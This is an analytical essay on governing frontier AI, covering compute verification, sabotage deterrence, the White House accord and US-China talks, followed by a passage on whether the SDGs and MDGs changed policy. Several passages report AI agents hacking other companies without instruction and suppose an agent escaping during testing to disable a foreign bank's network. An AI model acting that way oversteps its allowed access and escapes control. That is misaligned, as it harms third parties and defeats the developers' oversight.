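Much of the technology does not work yet. Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could defeat the methods that rely on chips and sensors until research and infrastructure have advanced substantially. Security features in current AI chips look unreliable, and most hardware flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. One of the leading ideas is a secure device attached to AI chips. Superpowers might have to rely on it, but funders gave only $4.1 million to its development in 2024.

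Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more optimistic, and argue that the most advanced AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This is more plausible for a company that cooperates than for a state determined to cheat.

Governments can begin with what they can already check. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited the number of their missile launchers because satellites could count them. They didn't agree to inspections on the ground until fifteen years later. The AI equivalent might be a limit on the largest data centres, which are hard to hide, backed by whistleblowers and intelligence. MIRI's draft also comes with a staged plan that begins with transparency. A crude early agreement would not stop a small secret project, but it could reassure each side that the other was not making a huge leap. It would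 also give both governments a reason to pay for better tools for checking compliance.

### Whether the limits would go out of date

At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Their upper threshold is a hundred times the lower one, a gap that would close in a little over four years. A model that once needed 10^24 operations would then need 10^22, which sixteen H100s can do in a week. Sudden advances could shorten that time. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress on its own.

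Lowering the thresholds every year would help for a while, but inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which MIRI's researchers consider wrong and perhaps impossible. So they want to restrict research too. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the technology, few enough for inspectors to interview. Restricting research is a logical answer, but it turns a treaty about chips into one about what scientists may investigate. The treaty would also have to cover approaches to AI that nobody has invented yet.

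Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can enforce such a limit indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced systems, so that governments understand each new ability and can prepare defences before it spreads. If governments needed more time, they could slow chip production. MIRI's researchers reply that some attacks, perhaps including engineered pandemics, may always be cheaper to launch than to stop.

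The choice between a long halt and a managed delay therefore depends largely on whether defence can keep up. A delay looks more realistic over forty years, since a halt would have to survive every improvement in algorithms and every change of government. But without an adequate defence against what follows, a delay would only postpone the disaster.

The timing for a limit on training has also become worse. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that governments should stop AI development before anyone trained a dangerous model, because afterwards they would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. By July 2026 OpenAI had agents that could break into other companies without being told to, and a limit on future training would not restrict those agents.

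### Whether an enforcing body could abuse its power

An organisation that knows where every large computing cluster is, and can switch some of them off, would be very powerful. A government could use the same system to watch its scientists or cripple a competitor. To reduce these risks, Baker and colleagues would exempt small users, keep declarations confidential, and require several parties to approve any use of technology that disables chips. They also don't recommend better lie detectors, which would make interviews far more useful, because governments could abuse them.

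This worry applies more strongly to MIRI's draft. The United States and China would be the first members of its executive council, which could add others later, and countries that stayed out would lose access to supervised chips. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan carries some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think the present course carries more, since between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. That is a fair answer to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who expects it in fifty years, or never, would have to accept two governments' control over a vital technology to prevent a danger that might not arise.

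Requiring several parties to agree before anyone acts is the most sensible protection, but if both Washington and Beijing must approve every penalty, neither will ever face one, just as the Security Council cannot punish either today. The treaty could then be enforced against Brazil or Kazakhstan, but not against the two countries most likely to build superintelligence. For those two, the real penalty would be that the other side stopped complying as well. If one of them can act alone instead, the other may see the treaty as a weapon.

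## The view that states, not global bodies, should manage the risk

Some people see little point in building a treaty body if it could not punish Washington or Beijing. They would have governments use their existing powers to regulate their own companies, make deals with rivals, and damage a rival's projects. They are all suspicious of global institutions but disagree about which of these powers governments should rely on most.

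### Each nation regulates its own companies

The US government holds this view more firmly than most. On 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a globalist scheme to control AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence" or SI. RedState's *Trump* (2026) quotes him promising to encourage the technology and leave any problems to the Justice Department and other law enforcement agencies. Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026) reports that he also rejected global taxes and global government. His objection is therefore to any authority above the nation, not only to global control of AI.

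Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

Trump took the same position in November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, where he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. But he then told Fox News that he and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He seems to object less to rules than to other countries having a say in them.

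There is a good case for national control. Only national governments have the courts and police to compel a company to obey. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so Congress could bind them with one law, whereas a UN rule would need broad agreement and then national laws to carry it out. Voters can also remove a government that regulates badly. Finally, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that the best defence against dangerous foreign models is for American companies to stay at the frontier. America would lose that defence if it slowed down under global rules and China secretly didn't.

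But Chinese officials can make this last argument too, and then both countries go faster. Bessent also claimed, wrongly, that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their own agents had hacked other companies. Being ahead does not protect a country from accidents at its own companies, and the most capable models may cause the worst ones.

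### The White House accord

The administration's main response to such accidents is a one-page agreement with the companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended but did not sign.

IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes the four layers of safeguards that the companies promised. On 3 December they met officials and set dates for each layer, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

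| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to stop them from hacking into systems unintentionally | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; set minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and fix any faults | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | To bring in an independent judge of whether the safeguards work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
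| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the process and receive the auditors' reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies agreed on dates a little over two months after signing, while governments took eleven months after the Global Digital Compact to agree on how the UN's AI Panel would work. The controls also apply during training, so they cover unreleased models.

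But the accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the government will not appoint the auditors, and there is no single testing method. The companies will instead coordinate through their own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026).

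Each company will therefore choose its auditor and help write the standards the auditor applies. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but those auditors work to standards their clients did not write, and directors who publish false accounts can go to prison. An AI company that ignores its safety auditor risks embarrassment and perhaps a stricter law later.

A stricter US law has become a little more likely. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and one of their representatives, Yassamin Ansari, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. National control needn't be lax. A future Congress could go much further than the UN is likely to, although its law would not apply to a Chinese company working in China.

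### A bargain between the two leading powers

People who want the United States and China to deal with each other directly think this gap matters most. The two countries have so much of the world's computing power that an agreement between them would cover most frontier development. They also wouldn't have to persuade nearly 200 other governments.

At talks with China the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security. On 24 September, Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. Late the next day, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents.

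China's State Council confirmed this on 26 September in nearly the same words, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces. But the Council called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", although the White House had claimed that the two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported.

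The channel could be useful. If an American company's AI agent escaped during a test and disabled part of a Chinese bank's network, Chinese officials would have to decide whether this was an accident or an attack. They would have less reason to retaliate if American officials called early with enough technical detail to help them shut the agent out.

Some observers have compared the US-China dialogue on AI to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. But neither Washington nor Beijing has made clear which AI incidents would justify a call or what the caller would have to reveal. A government also can't warn anyone about an accident that its companies have not noticed or have kept quiet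 about. Even if one side calls, the other may not answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the same day but did not say what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

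VOA reported in late November that no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's foreign ministry mentioned preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, but not limits on military systems. The public evidence for the understanding therefore comes mainly from American officials.

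Bessent's wording also leaves unclear which decisions need a person. Taken literally, his first sentence would require a person to take part in every military decision that AI makes, including each choice of target. His second covers only major actions, so a general could perhaps approve an operation and then let drones pick their own targets. Even having a person review every strike may offer little protection. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

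In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi promised to keep nuclear decisions under human control. That promise covered much less than the new understanding but was easier to interpret. The new understanding came as both countries' armed forces were adopting more AI. Seven weeks before Shenzhen, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced a new command for autonomous warfare.

Neither government agreed to slow AI development. Bessent insisted that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States must stay ahead. Trump repeated his slogan that whoever wins the technology wins. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

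Defenders of the bargain can reasonably answer that rivals have to start with small commitments. Neither army wants an AI to start a war by mistake, so neither gives up much by promising to keep people involved. Officials who meet regularly over small matters may also find it easier to deal with a larger one. But this bargain depends heavily on two men. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Guo Shan, an economist CNA interviewed, thinks the midterm defeat has already reduced Trump's ability to keep his promises.

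### Deterrence by sabotage

A third group expects rivals to restrain each other even without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate the world through AI. Dan Hendrycks of the American Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, wrote the paper and called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

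Suppose the United States starts a project that could give it superintelligence. If the project succeeds, China may be unable to resist American power. If the Americans lose control of the system, China may suffer along with everyone else. Either way, China has a strong reason to stop the project, and it probably can, because large data centres are hard to hide and depend on power and cooling. The United States can make the same threat to a Chinese project. If both governments understand this, neither should try to race ahead.

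Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of responses. A state would begin by spying, then covertly spoil a rival's training runs, then launch open cyberattacks on its data centres or their power supply. It would bomb them only if all that failed. To lower the risk of uncontrolled escalation, they recommend that states tell each other what the steps are and build data centres away from cities. They also want governments to keep advanced chips and stolen models away from terrorists, and to make more chips at home in case of a war over Taiwan. Much of this suits people who distrust global bodies, since each state can do it alone.

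To deter a nuclear attack, however, the Soviet Union only had to be able to hit back afterwards, not destroy American missiles in advance. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival finishes, while it is still guessing how close the rival is.

A simple calculation shows why that is dangerous. Suppose China thinks losing the race would be ten times as bad as the consequences of sabotage, including American retaliation, and is sure the sabotage would work. It should attack any project that it thinks has more than a 10 per cent chance of giving the United States dominance. If the Americans put the chance at 5 per cent and the Chinese at 15 per cent, the Americans will carry on with a project they regard as harmless, and the Chinese will attack it.

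In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that such misjudgements are likely. Spies can count chips and measure electricity use, but a crucial advance might be an algorithm that hardly shows up in either. A government could miss a real bid for dominance or mistake ordinary research for one. Spying more to reduce the uncertainty could also worsen relations.

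Sabotage may also only cause a delay, because a company can keep copies of a model in several places and restart a spoiled training run. Around 2010, Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium. In September 2026 Trump was at the UN defending his decision to go to war with Iran. That war had other causes as well, but the case gives little reason to expect that covert sabotage will settle a dispute. Against a nuclear power, the last step in escalation would be a preventive attack, which might start a nuclear war. If a government is unwilling to launch such an attack, its threats may not deter anybody.

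Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has always worked despite some uncertainty about red lines, and that states can clarify those lines by talking. Clearer lines would help, but the more each side has to know about the other's projects, the more MAIM needs the kind of inspections that treaty advocates want.

MAIM also does nothing about a race in which neither side pulls ahead. If American and Chinese companies advance at the same speed, neither side makes a bid for dominance or has a special reason to sabotage the other, yet both could lose control of what they build. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, seems to have a similar worry. In an essay on 22 November 2026, he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, and urged researchers to leave what he called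 the default path.

MAIM is more convincing as a prediction than as a plan. A state that feared for its survival might well attack a data centre, whether or not anyone had recommended it.

### Many authorities instead of one

Someone can reject both MAIM and a world AI agency and still want international rules. The Nobel-winning economist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation without privatising them or handing them to a central government. She found that many overlapping authorities, each with some independence, often did better than planners expected. She later applied the idea to climate change, arguing that cities, companies and regions should not wait for a single global solution.

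In AI, overlapping authorities could include national regulators, regional ones, standards bodies, insurers and several international organisations. The European Union's AI Act already applies to American companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe. If a regulator there writes a bad rule, others can see the result and avoid it, whereas a bad rule from a global body applies everywhere and leaves no country to try an alternative. A government or company that captured the global body would also gain influence everywhere at once, including over any system for disabling chips.

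Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp weighed these concerns in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). A central body can coordinate policy and stop companies and governments from seeking out the most lenient forum. But it can also be slow to set up and hard to change, a serious drawback when the technology changes every few months. They concluded that a well-designed central body could help, but that getting stuck with a bad one might be worse than having none.

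The argument works well for risks that societies can learn from. If one country allows a discriminatory hiring system, others can study the damage and ban similar ones. The argument works much less well for superintelligence, because a single country with weak rules could host a project that harms everyone, and there might be no chance to correct the mistake. The best version of the idea is probably for overlapping authorities to manage most uses of AI while a few governments agree on a minimum standard for the most dangerous models.

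### China's world organisation

China talks about global institutions much more warmly than the United States does. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for an equal right for every country to develop AI, respect for national sovereignty, and an end to exclusive blocs. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The action plan China published alongside the proposal covers shared infrastructure, open-source AI, technical standards, safety and help for developing countries, and gives the UN the main role in global governance. In July 2026 Xi repeated that no single country should dominate AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*.

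This appeals to governments that want more AI and resent American restrictions on chips. It would also suit China, which could expect to sell more equipment, spread its open models and influence technical standards. A country can accept the help for the same reasons it accepts a Chinese-built railway, without believing that Beijing is generous.

Despite its name, the proposed organisation could leave the main decisions to states. China wants it to spread the technology and coordinate standards while each government keeps control of AI on its own territory. The action plan would not let foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories. China and the United States are closer on this point than their speeches suggest, because neither has offered to accept a global body's limits on its most advanced AI work.

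### The countries left out

People in Brazil or Kenya would suffer as much as Americans from an engineered pandemic or an uncontrolled AI, but they have no representatives in Congress or at a meeting between Trump and Xi. They did not choose the risk, and most of the profits will go to other countries. Guterres argues that national measures are not enough because AI and its dangers cross borders, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*.

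Excluding other countries could also affect what the United States and China agree on. They might agree on how to avoid attacking each other by accident but do nothing about the harm their companies cause in Lagos. They could restrict other countries' access to AI in the name of safety and keep the benefits for themselves. Trump has already said he will not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he carried this out, countries that had hoped to host American computing power would have to use it remotely, buy from China or build their own.

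The usual reply is that small groups agree faster, and that people in excluded countries also benefit if a deal prevents a catastrophe. Guterres himself partly accepts this. In the week that Trump rejected global rules, Guterres urged the United States and China to open talks like those between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. A government can support such talks and still want a wider agreement afterwards.

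The ban on most nuclear tests shows how states can manage a global risk. In the 1950s and early 1960s, radioactive fallout from American, Soviet and British tests landed on countries that had no bombs and had never agreed to the tests. Wider disarmament talks in Geneva made little progress. In July 1963 the three governments met in Moscow and agreed in less than two weeks on a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They then opened it to all countries, and more than 100 joined.

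The three powers also served their own interests, since the treaty let them keep testing underground. France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. Even so, the treaty greatly reduced fallout, and other countries could read it, join it and hold the three powers to it. Trump and Xi have so far given other countries nothing similar on military AI, because the Shenzhen understanding has no published text.

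## Whether global goals change what governments do

The Shenzhen understanding has no published text, but the SDGs have a long one, and governments have had eleven years to act on it. If written goals change what governments do, some sign of it should be visible by now.

### How much of the agenda is on course

According to the United Nations' *Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026*, 36 per cent of targets are on track or making moderate progress, 49 per cent are moving too slowly, and 15 per cent have fallen below their 2015 level. These shares cover only the 139 targets with enough data to judge, so governments can show at least moderate progress on about 50 of the 169 targets they adopted.

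In *The SDG Index and Dashboards*, a chapter of SDSN's yearly report, Fuller, Iablonovski and colleagues (2026) found a much lower figure, with only 16.5 per cent of targets on course for 2030. They did not expect the world to achieve any of the 17 goals in full.

The two figures differ mainly because of the word "moderate". Where a target contains a number, UN statisticians extend the trend since 2015 to 2030 and work out how much of the promised change it would deliver. The United Nations' *Technical Note for Progress Assessment* (2026) gives the cut-off points:

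| UN category | Share of the promised change that the trend would deliver by 2030 | Share of the 139 targets |
|---|---|---|
| On track or met | 95 per cent or more | 15 per cent |
| Moderate progress | 50 to 95 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Marginal progress | 10 to 50 per cent | 32 per cent |
| Stagnation | 0 to 10 per cent | 17 per cent |
| Regression | Below zero | 15 per cent |

Suppose 40 per cent of people had a decent toilet in 2015 and 60 per cent had one in 2025, and the target is for everyone to have one by 2030. If the share kept growing at the same compound rate, it would reach about 73 per cent by 2030. That is 56 per cent of the promised rise from 40 to 100 per cent, so the UN would call it moderate progress, although more than a quarter of the population would still have no decent toilet.

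Only the top row covers targets the world will meet, and its 15 per cent is close to SDSN's 16.5. The agreement is partly luck, because the two organisations measure different things. According to SDSN's *Methodology* (2026), about a third of SDSN's data comes from less traditional sources, such as opinion polls and campaign groups. SDSN also gives more weight to more populous countries, and counts an indicator as on track only if it has improved both since 2015 and in the latest year.

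The UN grades vague targets more leniently. A target without a number counts as on track if its statistic improves by at least 2 per cent a year. Specialist agencies can correct a grade that looks implausible. The formula would have given the target on the genetic diversity of crops and livestock the highest grade, but experts lowered it because so many breeds remain at risk.

Neither organisation's figures show what the goals caused. The targets on internet use and mobile broadband are among the closest to being met, but phone companies had good reason to sell these services without any help from the UN. A missed target is also weak evidence about the goals' effect, since a pandemic or a war may have undone progress. The United Nations' short summary, *Key Messages The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026*, treats the gains since 2015 as proof that "purposeful global action transforms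 lives at scale". But the figures only show change since 2015, and measuring the goals' effect requires a comparison with what would have happened without them.

### What changed in politics

Frank Biermann, a political scientist at Utrecht University, and his colleagues looked for effects on politics instead. Sixty-one scholars reviewed more than 3,000 studies of the SDGs published between 2016 and April 2021. They distinguished discursive effects, which are changes in how people talk about policy; normative effects, which are changes to laws, regulations and policies because of the goals; and institutional effects, such as a new office to pursue the goals or a new task for an existing one.

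The goals' effects on how people talked were easy to find. By then 176 countries had presented reviews of their progress to the UN, and mayors, companies and campaigners had taken up the language of the goals.

Changes in law and policy were rare. Governments tended to choose the goals that fit their existing plans. Paraguay adopted its national plan for 2030 a year before the SDGs existed and never merged the two. Four years after the SDGs, South Africa adopted an energy plan in which coal would still supply 59 per cent of its electricity in 2030.

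Institutions changed a little more. The Netherlands set up coordinating bodies for the goals, and Germany got its ministries to discuss them with each other. But the reviewers found hardly any evidence that governments had moved substantial sums because of the goals, except in some cities and regions. This is probably the most telling result, because moving money means taking it from somebody, which is much harder than adding the SDG logo to an existing programme.

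Talk about the goals can still be useful. In several countries, campaign groups used the goals to hold officials to their promises. But some studies warned that companies were using the goals to make business as usual look virtuous.

In many of the studies the review covers, researchers assumed that if a government moved closer to the goals after 2015, the goals were the reason. That assumption would exaggerate the goals' influence, so it is unlikely to explain why the review found only limited influence. But the review could have missed a real effect, because the reviewers relied mostly on English-language journals, had little evidence from local governments and the poorest countries, and could cover only the first third of the goals' fifteen years.

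Biermann also led GLOBALGOALS, a six-year project on the same question, which found "only limited steering effects so far", according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of the research it funds. The two efforts overlap, so this finding adds little independent evidence. Van Zanten and Putintseva used a different method and got a similar result. They scored the policies of 170 countries on 84 indicators and found that only 21 per cent had policies that actively supported the goals. Even those countries may have adopted the policies for other reasons.

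### The lives saved under the earlier goals

The best evidence that goals can help comes from the MDGs. In *Change of Pace*, McArthur and Rasmussen (2017) compared how fast developing countries improved before and after those goals began. They counted the countries that sped up, tested whether the average change was larger than chance would explain, and estimated how many more people were alive as a result.

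To estimate how many children's lives faster progress saved, Brookings' *Taking stock (once more) of the Millennium Development Goal era* extends each country's average trend in child deaths from 1990 to 2000 out to 2015 and compares the result with actual deaths. It then repeats the comparison using the trend from 1996 to 2001. The updated estimates range from 9.7 million to 18.7 million children saved. Including deaths averted from HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and childbirth, the total is between 20.9 million and 30.3 million lives, about two-thirds of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

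Primary schooling improved too, with at least 74 million more children finishing than if the old trend had continued. Progress on hunger, water and sanitation was mixed, and progress on the environmental indicators did not consistently speed up.

These results rebut two common criticisms of the MDGs, that the world was already on course in 2000 for everything it achieved by 2015 and that China and India account for most of the acceleration. A third criticism, that economic growth caused the acceleration, is harder to dismiss. But anyone who makes it has to explain why growth sped up the fall in child deaths much more than it sped up the spread of clean water.

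McArthur and Rasmussen were careful not to claim that the MDGs caused the improvement, and they did not test for causality. Their range of estimates is another reason for caution. The higher estimate for children uses the trend across the whole 1990s as its baseline, while the lower one uses the trend from 1996 to 2001, when child deaths were already falling faster. Moving the baseline by a few years lowers the estimate by nine million lives, almost half of the higher figure.

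The 1990s are also a poor baseline. AIDS was spreading through Africa, several countries were at war, and many were deep in debt, so some recovery was likely even without global goals. Effective combinations of HIV drugs arrived only in 1996, and few Africans could afford them until makers of generic drugs cut the price sharply in the early 2000s. The MDGs may have helped persuade donors to pay for these drugs, which had been developed before the goals were set.

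Poor data adds to the uncertainty. In 2010, the official estimate of child mortality in developing countries for 2009 was 66 deaths per 1,000 births. By 2015, statisticians had revised the 2009 figure to 58. McArthur also had a stake in the answer, which he disclosed. He had managed the UN project that drew up the action plan for the MDGs.

Even a small effect would matter. If the goals caused only a tenth of the lower estimate, they saved about two million people. That is a very good result for a list of targets, and sceptics who call such lists worthless should explain why they are sure the share was smaller.

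### Why a proper test is difficult

Researchers can't compare countries that adopted the SDGs with similar countries that didn't, because every UN member adopted them on the same day. They could instead compare problems, for instance by checking whether deaths fell faster from diseases that the MDGs named than from similar diseases the goals left out. But donors may have chosen to name the diseases they already intended to fight, so a faster fall in deaths would not prove that the goals caused it.

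*Distributed Causality in the SDG Network* (2026) examines whether progress on one goal helps predict later progress on another. The clearest direct link it finds is between better education and lower inequality, and it finds no single goal that drives all the others. These findings might help a finance minister decide where to start, but the paper does not address whether adopting the goals changed anyone's decisions.

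SGAIN's *Is goal setting an effective strategy for global sustainability governance* addresses this question more directly than Biermann's review and is a little more hopeful. It notes that the European Union and many countries, rich and poor, still use the SDGs in their policy frameworks, and suggests that the goals are starting to become part of political and administrative systems. However, a government can include the goals in its policy frameworks without changing its budget.

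### When goals seem to work

The pattern of successes and failures gives some clues about what goals need, but it doesn't prove what caused either. McArthur and Rasmussen note that global health gained large new institutions, private donors, active research and far more public money during the MDG years. They ask which institutions, if any, had a similar responsibility for hunger and sanitation.

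Money is the most obvious condition. A health ministry that wants fewer malaria deaths needs bed nets and clinics, and a goal achieves little unless somebody pays for them. Goals may work best as a fundraising tool, because they give donors a shared purpose and a deadline.

A measurable outcome helps donors to see what they are getting. Statisticians can count child deaths, at least roughly, but people can argue forever about whether institutions have become more accountable. Better measurement is also the clearest effect of the SDGs. Nearly 40 per cent of their indicators had no agreed method of calculation at first, and now all of them do, which is unlikely to have happened without the goals. But governments can measure a problem precisely and still neglect it. The UN has good figures on carbon dioxide in the air, yet the concentration reached a new record in 2025.

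A **responsible agency** is one whose officials will be embarrassed if a goal is missed. A health ministry is responsible for a country's vaccination rate, but sanitation may be split among ministries of water, housing and health and hundreds of town councils, with none clearly in charge. In Africa, the rate of progress on sanitation nearly doubled after 2000, yet from 1990 to 2015 the continent closed only 7 per cent of the gap.

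Finally, goals do better when they **threaten few people's interests**. Vaccinating children threatens almost nobody, but closing a coal mine threatens the miners, the owners and the politicians they support. In Biermann's review, both rich and poor countries favoured the social and economic goals over the environmental ones.

These conditions tend to occur together, because donors like to fund things they can count and agencies form where there is funding. That makes it hard to know which condition matters most, and there have been only two sets of goals, which is a small sample for testing any theory. Still, the last condition looks the hardest to create on purpose, because donors can pay for a clinic or a statistics office more easily than they can make a coal company want to close.

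### The fall in aid and the American rejection

Two of these conditions have become much worse since 2025. Aid fell by 23.1 per cent that year, the largest fall on record, to roughly its level when the SDGs began. The United States shut its aid agency, USAID, in July 2025, and Britain, France and Germany also announced cuts. The UN expects further cuts in 2026.

Poor countries cannot easily make up the difference. For three years running, low- and middle-income countries have paid more on their foreign debts than they received in new loans. The UN estimates that developing countries are about $4 trillion a year short of the funding they need to meet the SDGs. Aid cuts have also affected the statistics offices that run household surveys, so the world may soon know less about how far it is falling behind on the goals.

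This episode is a test of what goals can do. Rich countries had promised in the SDGs to give more aid, and the UN tracked that promise every year with a clear number. When their priorities changed, they cut aid anyway. They might have cut more without the promise, but any such effect is hard to see.

The American objection is about sovereignty as well as money. In March 2025 a US diplomat, Edward Heartney, told the General Assembly that his government rejected and denounced the 2030 Agenda, which it regarded as a form of soft global governance at odds with American sovereignty. The Agenda has no legal force, so either the administration thought the goals had some influence anyway, or it saw that denouncing them would do it no harm.

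Argentina is the only country besides the United States that systematically opposes UN resolutions on sustainable development, which often win more than 170 of the 193 possible votes, according to SDSN. So far, 190 countries have taken part in the review process. The goals have clearly survived as a shared language without American support. It is more doubtful that they can survive as a programme, because the United States used to be the largest donor and work such as supplying HIV drugs needs money.

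Van Zanten and Putintseva found that far more countries vote for the goals than have policies to match. A large majority for a future AI goal would therefore be weak evidence that governments intended to act on it.

### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI

AI companies can afford to test their own models, so money is less of an obstacle than it was for malaria. But testing takes time, and a company that finds a serious fault may have to delay or abandon a valuable product. A global goal can attract money for something people already want to do, but it is much less clear that it can persuade a company to give up revenue or a government to give up a lead in AI.

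Measurement is worse, because any count of precautions is easy to game and much of the evidence would come from the companies being assessed.

Responsibility might be easier to assign for a goal on frontier AI than it was for the MDGs. Thousands of officials in dozens of countries share the blame for poor sanitation, while a few companies and two governments make most of the decisions about the most capable models. If a model escaped during testing, everyone would know whose it was. A goal could name these companies and governments and specify what each should do. The SDGs don't do this, because they address all governments at once. No international agency is currently responsible for making sure that frontier AI is safe.

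Having so few decision-makers is also a drawback, because if 190 countries adopted a goal and the United States ignored it, most of the danger would remain. China's support would be uncertain too, because although it votes for the SDGs, they have never required it to hold back a technology it considers vital.

In its conflicts of interest, AI is therefore more like coal than vaccines. Governments and companies want safe AI, but they also want profits, weapons and prestige, which come sooner. The SDG record suggests that when interests conflict in this way, a global goal on AI would mostly produce speeches, reviews and perhaps a few new offices.

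A public goal for AI could still have some value. Campaigners used the SDGs to shame officials, and staff at an AI company might use a public goal similarly to argue for another month of testing. Because so few people make the decisions about AI, persuading a handful of them could matter more than it would in sanitation. But this is only a hope, and it depends on those people caring more about their reputations than about coming first.

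The White House accord is a better template than the SDGs for a goal on frontier AI, because it gives named companies tasks with deadlines, which a journalist could check. But hiring an auditor costs these companies very little. The accord will face a harder test when an auditor advises one of them to hold back a model that its rivals are about to match.

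## Whether development prevents the kinds of conflict AI could cause

Even if the SDGs wouldn't restrain an AI company, their defenders can argue that development makes war less likely whatever the quarrel is about, so a richer and fairer world would get through the arrival of strong AI more peacefully. But a rebellion in a poor country, a war between the United States and China, and a dispute over whether to allow brain implants have different causes, and development may prevent one but not the others.

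### Where people are fighting now

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946 (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026). Thirteen were wars, meaning that they caused at least 1,000 battle deaths that year. Eight of the 65 conflicts were between states, up from two in 2023, including those between Iran and Israel and between India and Pakistan. In the other 57, governments fought rebels inside their own countries (WNYC, *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows*).

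Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) uses the same programme's data but gives a total of more than 255,000. Of Uppsala's total, about 76,500 died in deliberate attacks on civilians, especially in Sudan.

Civil conflicts are much more common than wars between states, but the war between Russia and Ukraine caused about 62 per cent of all battle deaths. Neither country is among the world's poorest, and the World Bank moved Russia into its high-income group in 2024.

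### Poverty and civil war

The case that development prevents conflict is strongest for civil war. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), James Fearon and David Laitin studied 127 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. They estimated that a country poorer than nine-tenths of the others had an 18 per cent chance of a civil war starting within a decade. The chance was 11 per cent for a country with median income and 1 per cent for one richer than nine-tenths of the others. Once they took income into account, countries with more ethnic or religious groups were no more likely to have a civil war.

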